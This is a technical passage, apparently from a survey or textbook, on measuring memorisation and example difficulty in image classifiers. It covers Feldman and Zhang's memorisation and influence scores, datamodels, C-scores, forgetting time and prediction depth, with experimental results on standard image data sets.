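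The method estimates the average effect of adding an image to a random subset, so the networks train on less data than the full set provides. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 reached a test accuracy of about 76% with all the training data and 72.3% with 70% of it. Since the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap, and these networks fit nearly all their training data, the average score should be about 0.28 on the subsets and 0.24 on the full set. Larger subsets would reduce this discrepancy but leave fewer networks trained without a given image, so Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise.

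### How large the error is

Feldman and Zhang proved a limit on the estimator's expected squared error. If *p* is the smaller of the share of images in a subset and the share left out, here 0.3, then

$$\text{expected squared error}\;\le\;\frac{1}{p(1-p)\,t}+\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{pt}{16}\right)$$

The first term comes from estimating two probabilities with a limited number of networks. The second covers the chance that an image is included in, or left out of, far fewer subsets than expected, and it is negligible here. For *t* = 2,000 the first term is 1/420, or about 0.0024, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.05. For *t* = 4,000 the standard deviation is at most about 0.035.

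The real error is smaller, because the proof uses half of the networks for each probability and allows for an image appearing in only half of the expected number of subsets, while Feldman and Zhang used all the networks for both. The variance of a share estimated from *k* independent networks is at most 1/(4*k*), which gives the score a worst-case standard deviation of about 0.024 for 2,000 networks and 0.017 for 4,000. These limits apply to the subset version of the score and do not show how far it is from the leave-one-out score. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that Feldman and Zhang had never compared the two on a small data set.

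### The results of 2020

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. Few MNIST images had high memorisation scores, as the theory would predict for a set with little variety and thousands of examples of each digit. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored 0.3 or more.

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measured how much memorised images contribute to test accuracy by removing all images at or above a given memorisation score, retraining, and comparing the result with removing the same number of random images. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images that scored at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6.

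They then looked for individual training images that affected predictions on individual test images. A pair qualified if both images had the same class label, the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15.

| Data set | Qualifying pairs | Test images in those pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
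| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

In most pairs, the two images looked alike and were unusual for their class. The last column matters because the theory's argument relies on singletons. But "only one" is relative to the threshold, since a test image with one training image above 0.15 may also depend on several others just below it.

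To check the CIFAR-100 pairs, Feldman and Zhang retrained without the training images in them, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Removing these training images therefore barely lowered accuracy on test images other than the ones they resembled, as one would expect from Feldman's model of separate subpopulations.

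The ImageNet pairs explain much less of the accuracy loss. If removing the paired training images lowered accuracy on each of the 1,462 test images by 15 to 40 points, overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Most of the 3.4 points lost by removing every memorised image must therefore come from influences too small to count as pairs.

### Chance, selection and duplicates

About 64 million ImageNet pairs share a class, and a search through that many could turn noise into apparent discoveries. If the error were as large as the proven limit of 0.05, the influence threshold of 0.15 would be only three standard deviations above zero, and tens of thousands of pairs with no real influence could pass it. With the worst-case error of 0.024 that applies in practice, the threshold is about six standard deviations above zero, and one would expect fewer than one false pair. Noise alone therefore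 did not produce the 1,641 pairs.

Noise affects which pairs fall just above or below the threshold. Feldman and Zhang ran the whole selection on CIFAR-100 twice, with 2,000 new networks each time, and got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of the pairs in each set were also in the other. The estimates for pairs just above 0.15 are probably a little too high, since selection favours pairs whose influence was overestimated by chance. The retraining check does not depend on these estimates, and its drop of about 27 points on the selected images shows that the influences as a group are real.

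Duplicates are a more serious concern. Feldman and Zhang found that influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-identical images or photographs from the same session. CIFAR-100 has many of these because its creators collected several versions of the same picture, and the random split put some in the training set and others in the test set. Another reviewer of Feldman and Zhang argued that a real outlier would rarely have a match in the test set, and that the long-tail explanation might seem to work only because of such duplicates. If so, the explanation would matter less in practice for data sets without them.

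Several facts limit this objection. More than 80% of the influential pairs that Feldman and Zhang found had an influence below 0.4, and in most of those the images looked similar but came from different sets of photographs. The long-tail theory also predicts some matches. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, so a subpopulation with a frequency of one in 1.28 million has about a 4% chance of appearing in the test set. The equivalent chance for CIFAR-100 is about 18%. Because ImageNet has hundreds of thousands of memorised images, even a 4% chance produces many pairs.

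Duplicates still inflate the figures for the CIFAR data sets. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to compare each CIFAR-10 test image with the ten training images that most affected predictions on it. For roughly 10% of the test set, more than half of the workers judged that at least one of the ten came from the same scene. A classifier deployed on new photographs will not usually have trained on images of the same scenes, so the ImageNet figure of 2.92% is probably a better guide to what memorisation is worth in practice than the 8.88% for CIFAR-100. In its summary of the reviews, the conference called Feldman and Zhang's paper "suggestive, but not definitive" on the long-tail hypothesis.

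### Other networks, and a shortcut that failed

To see how much the results depended on the network, Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 estimates with ResNet-18 (a smaller version of the same design), Inception and DenseNet-100. They found broadly the same memorised images and pairs with each. The estimates differed more between networks whose accuracies differed more, which is natural because the score compares accuracies.

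Thousands of training runs still take a lot of compute, mostly because each run trains the whole network from scratch. Feldman and Zhang tried to avoid this by training one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and keeping everything except its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a label. They then trained only a new last layer on each random subset, which was 720 times faster.

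Retraining only the last layer failed to reproduce the memorisation scores. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The method still found 457 pairs with influences above 0.15, but most of the images in them looked nothing alike. The new last layers reached 75.8% test accuracy on 70% of the data, almost the same as a network trained on everything, because the rest of the network had already trained on everything. Those earlier layers already represented the memorised images similarly to others of their class, so leaving one out of the last layer's training made little difference. Feldman and Zhang concluded that most memorisation happens before the last layer. A method that estimates scores with less computation therefore can't treat a network as trained without an image if any part of it was trained on that image.

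The 2020 figures come from networks that were less accurate than the best of their time. Feldman and Zhang had to run their training procedures thousands of times, so they chose ones that needed little compute, and their ResNet-50 reached about 73% accuracy on ImageNet. A network with the same training accuracy but better accuracy on new images must have a lower average memorisation score.

More recent estimates show the same general distribution, with most images scoring near zero and a minority scoring high. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found very similar distributions on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. On CIFAR-10, the transformers memorised slightly less than a ResNet-18.

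The scores, however, depend on the task. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) trained networks on tasks with equal numbers of images but different numbers of classes. The average score was below 0.2 for subsets of CIFAR-10 and above 0.4 for a task with more classes. Cutting CIFAR-10 to a tenth of its size raised the most common score from about 0 to about 0.1. More classes and fewer images both lower accuracy on new data, which raises the average score. The finding that networks memorise 32% of ImageNet therefore applies to one network, one subset size and one set of 1,000 classes.

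### Predictions that depend on groups of images

The memorisation score measures the effect of one image, so it misses what a network learns from a small group. If a training set contains two almost identical photographs of an unusual bobsled, a network can learn to label either one from the other. Both therefore get low scores, even though a network trained without the pair would mislabel them. The reviewer who raised the problem of duplicates also proposed a memorisation score for groups of images.

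Ilyas and colleagues extended the subset method to study groups. They trained nearly four million small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and of a collection of satellite photographs. For each test image they fitted a formula, which they called a datamodel, that predicts a network's margin on that image by adding up a weight for every training image the network had seen. The margin is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class.

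For new random subsets of CIFAR-10, the margins predicted by these sums had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins. When Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images and retrained, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. Nobody has a good explanation of why adding up the effects of individual images predicts the result of training a deep network so well.

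Feldman and Zhang's influence estimate is closely related to datamodels. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for subsets containing half of the data and an unlimited number of networks, the estimate is a rescaled datamodel that predicts only whether the network is right. In tests, the estimate predicted network behaviour much less accurately than the full datamodel, which uses margins, more networks, and a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Datamodels successfully predict the effects of removing images, which supports the general approach of retraining on subsets but does not directly validate the influence of any single image in the 2020 pairs.

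Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to search for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image, and confirmed most of the results by retraining. For about half of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Many correct predictions therefore depend on dozens or hundreds of images, which is well above the single image in the simplest version of the long-tail theory but far fewer than a class of 5,000.

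The subset size determines which of these effects an experiment can detect. An ordinary aeroplane against a blue sky depends on hundreds of similar pictures. If each subset contains most of the data, enough of those pictures are always present that no single one seems to matter. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group and so reveal its combined effect. Larger subsets are better for an atypical image that depends on two or three others, because they isolate an effect that small subsets obscure. Feldman and Zhang's 70% subsets are suited to finding lone representatives, which their hypothesis concerned, but will underestimate how often networks rely on small groups.

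Ilyas and colleagues also grouped test images by which training images affected the network's output on them. Images in each group shared distinctive features, such as a similar pose or background. This supports Feldman's assumption that classes contain subpopulations that matter for the network, even if nobody labelled them.

### What the removal experiment can prove

The ImageNet comparison between 3.4 and 2.6 points is weaker evidence than the pairs. A memorised image was worth about 1.3 times as much as one picked at random, and the 0.8-point difference is probably not chance, although it rests on five training runs per setting. Two things make memorised images look less valuable than they are: about a third of the randomly chosen images were themselves memorised, and the memorised set contained mislabelled images that networks are better off without. However, removing images by score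 also takes more from hard classes than from easy ones, and this imbalance may reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to rare subpopulations, which would make memorised images look more valuable. Removing the same number of low-scoring images, with the classes kept in proportion, would have been a better test.

The loss is also small compared with Feldman's illustration. In the Zipf example, failing to fit a singleton added about 0.47/*n* to the error, where *n* is the number of training images. Removing 32% of ImageNet lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, or about 0.11/*n* per image removed. The two figures need not agree, because many images with a score of 0.3 are not singletons and memorising an image may help a network only a little on similar images. But if the ImageNet figure is typical, memorising an image reduces error by about a quarter as much as in the illustration.

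A deeper problem is that the experiment removes the picture along with its label. A network that never trains on a picture of an ostrich seen from behind cannot memorise its label, "bird", and it also loses whatever the picture could have taught it about feathers and long legs. The fall in accuracy shows that rare images carry information the rest of the data lack, but not that a network has to memorise their labels to use it. In Feldman's basic model, using a rare point's information is the same as memorising its label, because points have no features. Testing whether memorisation is necessary for photographs requires keeping the images in the training set while preventing the network from memorising their labels.

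### Suppressing memorisation during training

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image an extra random label and trained a small added layer to predict this label from the network's internal description of the image. The layer can succeed only if the description preserves details that identify individual images. Normally, training this layer doesn't affect the rest of the network. To suppress memorisation, they added a penalty that trains the rest of the network to make the layer fail.

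The ImageNet experiments used a vision transformer that reached about 93% accuracy on its training data. Without the penalty, the extra layer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels, each chosen from 100,000 possibilities. At its best strength, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5% and lowered training accuracy. Reshuffling the random labels in every pass through the data, which left nothing to memorise, removed the benefit. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged, with both a convolutional network and a transformer.

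Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to how thoroughly the data cover each class. With enough examples, a network that cannot use details of individual images has to learn features common to the class. With too few, the common features may be accidents of the sample, and remembering individual images works better. To test this, they trained on portions of ImageNet and found that the penalty helped only when most of the data were available. They also trained on a version of ImageNet that deliberately contains few images of some classes, where networks with memorisation suppressed failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. These results fit the long-tail theory, though a rare class is not quite the same as a rare subpopulation inside a common one. Suppression did less damage on ciFAIR-100, an existing version of CIFAR-100 with the duplicated test images replaced,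 so duplicates again explain some of the harm on CIFAR-100.

The ImageNet result, in which the network memorised less and predicted better, is compatible with Feldman's theorem, which concerns learners near the best achievable accuracy and allows a network further away to gain by memorising less. The transformer's 67% without the penalty was well below the 73% that Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50 had reached in 2020. The penalty also gave no benefit when Becker and colleagues applied it to all twelve layers. When they applied it only to the last layer, it pushed some of the information that identifies individual images into earlier layers, so part of the gain may come from where the network stores that information.

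It is also unclear how much the penalty affects memorisation in Feldman's sense. On CIFAR-100, the networks fitted their training labels as well as before but did worse on new images, so their generalisation gap grew and their average memorisation score must have grown too. Becker and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between Feldman and Zhang's scores for CIFAR-100 images and how often the extra layer predicted an image's random label. They argue that Feldman's score really measures how well a network generalises to an image from the rest of the data, and that random labels measure memorisation itself. The two methods may instead measure different kinds of memorisation. Feldman's score measures whether a network needs to train on an image to get its real label right, and the long-tail theory makes claims only about this. Random labels measure whether the network's internal description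 identifies the image at all.

### Memorised exceptions to a bad rule

In the cases so far, memorising an atypical image either helps on similar images or wastes effort, but it can also stop a network from learning something better. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network learning to tell cows from camels when most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. The network can classify most of the pictures correctly from the ground alone. If it cannot memorise the exceptions, such as a camel on grass, it has to learn what the animals look like to reduce its remaining training errors. If it can memorise them, those errors disappear and training no longer pushes it to stop relying on the ground.

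Bayat and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier. Each input has a feature that always reflects the true class, a stronger background feature that usually matches the class, and many noise features unique to that example. With enough training data and very light weight decay, the classifier fits the training set perfectly whether or not the noise is present. Without noise, it relies on the true feature and labels new examples correctly. With enough noise, it uses the noise to memorise the exceptions and labels new examples by their background. If new cows and camels are equally likely to stand on grass or sand, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

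They looked for the same pattern in Waterbirds, a data set in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Using a fast approximation to the memorisation score, they found higher scores for birds on an unusual background. They then trained networks with a method that puts more emphasis on examples that networks trained without them get wrong. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 72.6% to 88.1%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. The approximate scores fell and became similar for common and uncommon combinations. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%.

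These results do not refute the long-tail theory. Bayat and colleagues accept that memorisation can be essential in other cases, and their theorem assumes that test data come from a different source than training data. In Feldman's model, the labels of different subpopulations are unrelated, so there is no better rule for the network to learn, whereas the camel on grass needs memorising only because the network has learned a rule about the ground. A high score on such an image therefore shows that the network, trained as it was, could not predict the label from the rest of the data, but not that every possible network would have to memorise it. The 2020 experiments could not distinguish such images from real singletons.

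### Images built to get high scores

A high memorisation score is also easy to produce on purpose. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, consider a market in which sellers are paid more for training images with high scores. To produce high scores, they treated the pixel values of ordinary images as matrices and replaced each matrix with its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix. They then rescaled the values to form an image again and kept the original label. The resulting images no longer look like natural pictures.

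To test the attack on Feldman's score itself, they used the subset method with 100 networks per estimate and subsets of 70%. With VGG-11, altering ten images raised their average score from 0.01 to 0.63 on MNIST and from 0.23 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10. The error for a single image could be as large as 0.11, which is far too small to explain these increases. Altering 1,000 images raised the average score by only 0.20 on MNIST and 0.09 on CIFAR-10, probably because the altered images were no longer rare and networks could learn about one from the others.

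The altered images raised sellers' scores but barely changed test accuracy. In Feldman's terms they are manufactured outliers, since no future photograph will resemble them. A buyer who wanted to pay for useful images would have to measure their influence on test data instead.

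## Scores that rank examples by difficulty

The subset method gives every image in a data set a memorisation score, but it takes thousands of training runs and can give an atypical image the same score as a mislabelled one. Other scores need less computation or distinguish between kinds of hard example. Some of this work helped to prompt the long-tail theory. Carlini and colleagues first circulated a comparison of five scores in 2018, the year before Feldman's paper. Feldman wrote that the theory came partly from trying to understand why private training methods lose accuracy and which examples they get wrong, and cited the comparison as a thorough exploration of that question. Jiang and colleagues developed the consistency score, or C-score, at about the same time as the retraining experiments. They arrived at it independently but used Feldman and Zhang's framework of random subsets to compute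 it.

### Five measures of how well the data represent an example

Carlini and colleagues deliberately left "well represented" undefined. They chose five measures that could each serve as a definition and studied where the measures agreed.

*Adversarial distance* is the size of the smallest change to an image's pixels that makes a network change its answer. A search procedure follows the network's gradients to find a small change that works, and the score is the size of that change. An earlier method counted the search's steps instead. Measuring the size is more accurate, but takes 10 to 100 times as long.

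*Holdout retraining* takes a network trained in the usual way and continues training it on a separate set of data, with a smaller learning rate, until the loss stops falling. An example's score is the difference between the network's output probabilities for it before and after this extra training. If the new data contain images similar to the example, the output should hardly change. Training a second network from scratch did not work, because the randomness of training made the rankings unstable.

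Two measures use a collection of *N* networks. *Ensemble agreement* compares the class probabilities *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) that each pair of networks gives for an image, and *model confidence* averages the highest probability that each network gives to any class:

$$\mathrm{agr}(x)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{JS}\big(f_i(x),f_j(x)\big)\qquad \mathrm{conf}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max f_i(x)$$

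JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, so a low agr means close agreement. On ImageNet, the collection consisted of eleven published networks of different designs.

The *privacy* measure uses networks trained with differential privacy at a range of privacy budgets, ε. Private training limits the effect of each example and adds noise, so a network can learn only what many examples have in common. An example's score is the smallest ε at which a private network classifies it correctly and at least 90% of the less private networks do too. If the budgets are 1, 2, 4 and 8, an image classified correctly only at 4 and 8 scores 4, and one classified correctly at every budget scores 1.

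Only the privacy measure compares the network's answer with the label. Jiang and colleagues criticised ensemble agreement for ignoring the label. Networks that had not trained on a horse labelled "donkey" might all confidently answer "horse", and networks that had trained on it might all confidently answer "donkey". The picture would count as well represented in both cases.

### Agreement, human judgement and disagreement

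Carlini and colleagues computed the measures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found strong correlations overall on all four. Ensemble agreement and confidence correlated most strongly with each other, as one would expect, since both summarise the same networks. On the three smaller data sets, adversarial distance also correlated very strongly with holdout retraining. Presumably both measure how close an example lies to the boundary between classes, since adversarial distance involves moving the example and holdout retraining moves the boundary. On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most with agreement and confidence.

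The rankings were compared with the judgements of 400 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who assessed over 100,000 images from the three smaller data sets. Each person saw nine random images of one class and picked either the best or the worst example of the class. People found it much easier to recognise a bad example than a typical one. In a side study, 50 people who judged identical sets of nine agreed on the worst image 80% of the time but on the best only 27% of the time, compared with 11% for random choices.

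People's choices loosely followed all five rankings. When people chose the worst of nine random MNIST digits, 25% of their choices were among the tenth of images with the smallest adversarial distance, compared with the 10% expected from random clicking. Always picking the image with the smallest distance would have given about 61%, the chance that nine random images include at least one from that tenth.

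The exceptions to the correlations are more useful than the correlations themselves. Networks label the digit "1" in MNIST with very high confidence, yet a small change to the pixels is enough to turn it into another digit. Carlini and colleagues used such disagreements to sort images into three groups:

- *Memorised exceptions* are among the top 25% on agreement and confidence, but in the bottom half on the boundary measures and on privacy. Besides the odd shirts described earlier, these include sneakers that look like ankle boots.
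- *Uncommon submodes* are among the bottom 25% on privacy but in the top half on the other measures. In MNIST, every "1" written with serifs fell into such a group.
- *Canonical prototypes* rank near the top on everything.

The serif "1" is close to what Feldman means by an atypical example. It is a correct, recognisable digit that ordinary networks learn easily, but there are too few serif 1s for a private network to learn them. The memorised exceptions are a mixture of wrong labels, ambiguous pictures and oddities, so combining the measures isolates suspicious images but does not show which are mislabelled.

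Carlini and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of the data to see which examples were most useful. On CIFAR-10, training on 5,000 images from just above the middle of the ranking by adversarial distance gave 77% test accuracy, higher than training on 5,000 from either end. Training on the best-represented images gave higher accuracy than training on the least-represented ones for sets of up to about 20,000 images, and lower accuracy for larger sets. On Fashion-MNIST the switch came at about 10,000 images, and on MNIST the least-represented digits were always better. These results fit the long-tail theory, in which rare cases account for much of the remaining error once a network has learned the common ones. But this is not a clean test of the theory, because an image near the boundary between classes need not be rare.

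### The consistency score

The C-score of an input *x* with label *y* is the expected accuracy, on that one example, of networks trained on *n* random examples that do not include it:

$$C_{A,\mathcal{P},n}(x,y)=\mathop{\mathbf{E}}_{D\sim\mathcal{P}^{n}}\Big[\Pr_{h\sim A(D)}[h(x)=y]\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the data source, *D* is a training set of *n* examples from it, and *h* is a network that the algorithm *A* trains on *D*. Jiang and colleagues could not draw unlimited new training sets from the source, so they estimated the score with the subset method, using only the networks that had not trained on the image.

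An image's score depends on the size of the training subsets. When networks train on 10% of CIFAR-10, many images bunch together at low scores, and at 90% most bunch together near 1, so neither size separates images well. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine sizes, from 10% to 90%, and averaged the nine scores. When they divided the images into 30 bins by this average, the bins kept the same order at every size, so a single size can replace all nine. The size that best reproduced the averaged ranking was 10% for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10 and 40 to 50% for CIFAR-100. Running all nine sizes on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so they used only 70%. Their checks on CIFAR-10 suggest that 500 to 600 networks are enough for a reliable ranking.

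Networks classify some of the lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 images less accurately than random guessing would. Jiang and colleagues found that the scores of these images fell as the training set grew. They compare this with children who first say "went", then learn the rule for regular verbs and say "goed". Similarly, as a network learns one class better, it becomes more likely to misclassify an ambiguous picture from another class that resembles it.

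For networks that fit nearly all their training data, the memorisation score is close to 1 − *C*, because *C* is the second probability in Feldman and Zhang's estimate. This approximation fails when networks do not fit the example. Suppose that, under strong regularisation, networks label an image correctly in only 30% of runs that include it and 10% of runs that don't. Its C-score is 0.10, but its memorisation score is 0.20, not the 0.90 that 1 − *C* would give. Private training produces the same discrepancy for many examples. The averaged C-score also combines nine training-set sizes, so one can compare its ranking with a ranking by memorisation, but not the values themselves. C-scores exist for any labelled example, including test images, whereas memorisation scores exist only for training examples.

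The rankings show how much classes differ in variety. In ImageNet, almost every picture of the orchid "yellow lady's slipper" has a high C-score, and even the lowest-ranked ones share the colours of the rest. "Weasel" has many pictures with high scores and many with low ones. The most common pattern is a large majority of regular images and a minority of outliers and ambiguous pictures, as the long-tail theory assumes.

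An image's rank also depends on how many others resemble it. Jiang and colleagues trained on a reduced version of CIFAR-10 with about 400 images in each band of C-scores. After about 50 epochs (passes through the training data), the lowest-scoring images passed 30% training accuracy, compared with under 20% at the same point on the full data. High-scoring images took longer to learn than before, because most of the images resembling them had been removed. The model still learned the two extremes at different speeds, probably because high-scoring images resemble one another while low-scoring ones are unusual in many different ways.

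A low C-score can mean that an image is rare or that it is mislabelled, and the order within the low scores helps a little in telling which. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, removing the lowest-ranked images raised test accuracy at first but lowered it after about 10,000 had been removed. Most of the mislabelled images were at the very bottom of the ranking, and rare but correctly labelled images were just above them. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-ranked images was no better than removing images at random.

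### Scores from a single training run

Training hundreds of networks is impractical for most purposes, so Jiang and colleagues looked for substitute scores that need only one. Their first idea was that a regular image lies close to others with the same label. Distances between raw pixels were almost useless as a score. Distances between the network's internal representations of images worked better, provided that neighbours from other classes counted against an image.

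The best substitute for the C-score was the speed at which a network learns an example. This speed is measured as the probability that the network gives to the example's label, averaged over all epochs so far. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between this average and the C-score peaked at about 0.9. The likely reason is that similar examples push the network's weights in the same direction, so the network learns them early, while an outlier has to change the weights alone. The strong correlation is still surprising, because the C-score concerns networks that never trained on the image, while learning speed comes from a network that did.

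Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10 and found over 95% of the corrupted images using either this average or a similar one based on accuracy. A third statistic, the number of times an example goes from right to wrong during training, correlates with the C-score almost as well but is poor at finding wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, Maini and colleagues found that it ranked mislabelled images as less suspicious than correctly labelled ones. They suggest that networks often learn wrong labels so late that they have little time to forget them. A substitute for the C-score can therefore correlate well with it over a whole data set but still work poorly on the few examples of most interest.

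In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite proposed two scores that identify important examples very early in training. One measures the size of the example's gradient and the other the size of the network's error on it, both averaged over several random starting points. In *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal (2022) ranks examples by how much their gradients vary, and reports that corrupted and memorised examples are over-represented among those that vary most. Like the C-score, these scores place examples on a single scale from easy to hard.

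### Forgetting on a second set of data

Maini and colleagues wanted to separate examples that are hard for different reasons. They split the training data into two halves, trained a network on the first until it labelled every example correctly, and then continued training on the second half only. Two numbers describe each example in the first half. Its *learning time* is the epoch of the first stage after which the network always gets it right. Its *second-split forgetting time* is the epoch of the second stage after which the network never gets it right again:

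$$\mathrm{ssft}_i=\min\{t^*:\ \hat{y}_i^{\,t}\neq y_i\ \text{for all } t\ge t^*\}$$

where ŷ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*t*</sup> is the network's answer for example *i* after *t* epochs on the second half.

The second half contains hundreds of correctly labelled horses, and each of them pushes the network towards calling the horse labelled "donkey" a horse, so the network soon forgets the wrong label. The second half probably contains no ostrich seen from behind, so nothing in it contradicts the memorised label for that picture, which fades only slowly as the weights drift. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers in very high dimensions, where each group of examples has its own direction. If training on the second half continues indefinitely, the classifier forgets the rare example too, but there is an intermediate period in which it has forgotten the wrong label and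 still remembers the rare example. Examples that are merely complicated, with plenty of similar ones in both halves, are never forgotten.

Holdout retraining uses almost the same procedure, but Carlini and colleagues retrained with a small learning rate and measured how far the model's output moved. They did not use the method to separate wrong labels from rare examples.

Maini and colleagues tested each kind of difficulty separately. To test rare examples, they used the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, each made up of five narrower classes, and reduced these five to 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images respectively. Learning time depended strongly on the size of the narrower class, but forgetting time hardly depended on it. To test wrong labels, they changed 10% of the labels at random. The next table gives the probability that a score ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a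 random correctly labelled one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Data set | Learning time | Average accuracy during first stage | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

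Maini and colleagues' figures don't quite support their description of forgetting time as better than the alternatives on every data set. Average accuracy was better on CIFAR-100, and the average probability of the right label reached 0.947 on CIFAR-10. Combining learning and forgetting did at least as well as any single score on every data set.

Forgetting time has a clearer advantage in avoiding the removal of useful, correctly labelled images. Removing the images that CIFAR-10 networks learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing random images, as the long-tail theory would predict if many of them are atypical. Removing the images that networks forgot first raised accuracy when some labels were wrong, and did less harm than random removal when all labels were correct.

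Fast forgetting still doesn't prove that a label is wrong. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the images it forgot first included aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. Their labels were right, but the network had learned to go by the background, and the second half of the data reinforced that rule. These images are memorised exceptions to a bad rule, like the camel on grass. Forgetting time therefore distinguishes between examples that conflict with what the network learned from the rest of the data and examples on which the rest of the data have no bearing.

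The experiments with random wrong labels probably test the easy case too, because people tend to mislabel similar pictures in the same way. If the second half contains the same mistake, it may support the wrong label instead of contradicting it.

The score is fairly stable across random seeds, with a correlation of 0.81, against 0.52 for learning time. It depends on the learning rate of the second stage. If the rate is very small, a large network can learn the new data without forgetting anything, and if it is very large, the network forgets everything.

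### How deep in the network the answer forms

Baldock and colleagues measured difficulty using the layers of the trained network instead of its training history. Each layer produces a new internal description of the image. At every layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar descriptions and took a vote among their labels. An image's *prediction depth* is the earliest layer at which this vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. For a plain picture of a clock, the vote may be settled at the input, while for a confusing picture it may change until the last layer.

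Depth is related to several of the other scores. Networks learn shallow images earlier, and shallow images have larger adversarial distances (on CIFAR-10, the correlation between depth and the logarithm of the estimated distance was −0.69). Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on random 90% portions of CIFAR-10 and found each image's *consensus class*, the class that most networks predicted when they had not trained on it. The shallower an image was, the larger the share of networks that predicted its consensus class, whether or not that class was correct. Shallow images therefore tend to have C-scores near 1 or near 0.

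Depth separates images that have the same C-score. Suppose that 10% of networks correctly label each of two "bird" images. Nearly all the other networks label the first an aeroplane, but their labels for the second are spread over several classes. Both images have a C-score of 0.10, but the first has a small depth and the second a large one.

Measuring depth twice gives more information, once in networks that trained on the image and once in networks that did not. The four groups of birds described earlier come from this comparison:

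| | Shallow when in the training data | Deep when in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Shallow when left out** | Easy, such as small garden birds | Looks like another class, such as birds against blue sky, and most wrong labels |
| **Deep when left out** | Ambiguous only without the label, such as ostriches | Ambiguous either way: unclear photographs and rare sub-groups |

The method therefore separates mislabelled images from ostriches but puts some atypical images in the same group as unreadable ones. Mislabelled images have a high prediction depth when they are in the training set because the early layers group them with their true class. Baldock and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels and found that the votes in the early layers favoured the original labels, while the random labels won only in later layers.

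Baldock and colleagues also used depth to correct errors. They took the 100 CIFAR-10 images that were most clearly ambiguous without their labels but not with them. The full network got 25% of these right when it had not trained on them, and the vote at the fourth layer got 98% right. The improvement is partly a result of choosing images that are shallow in training. The neighbours of such images in the early layers already share their labels, so an early vote should do well on them. Choosing these images also requires their labels, so the method can't identify which new photographs would benefit.

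### Outliers that networks fit and outliers they do not

The C-score and the memorisation score disagree when a network does not fit a hard example, and a study of privacy attacks suggests that this happens in ordinary training too. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether an example was in a model's training set. The strongest attack in the paper trains 256 further networks, half with the example and half without, and compares the losses, which is nearly the comparison that defines the memorisation score.

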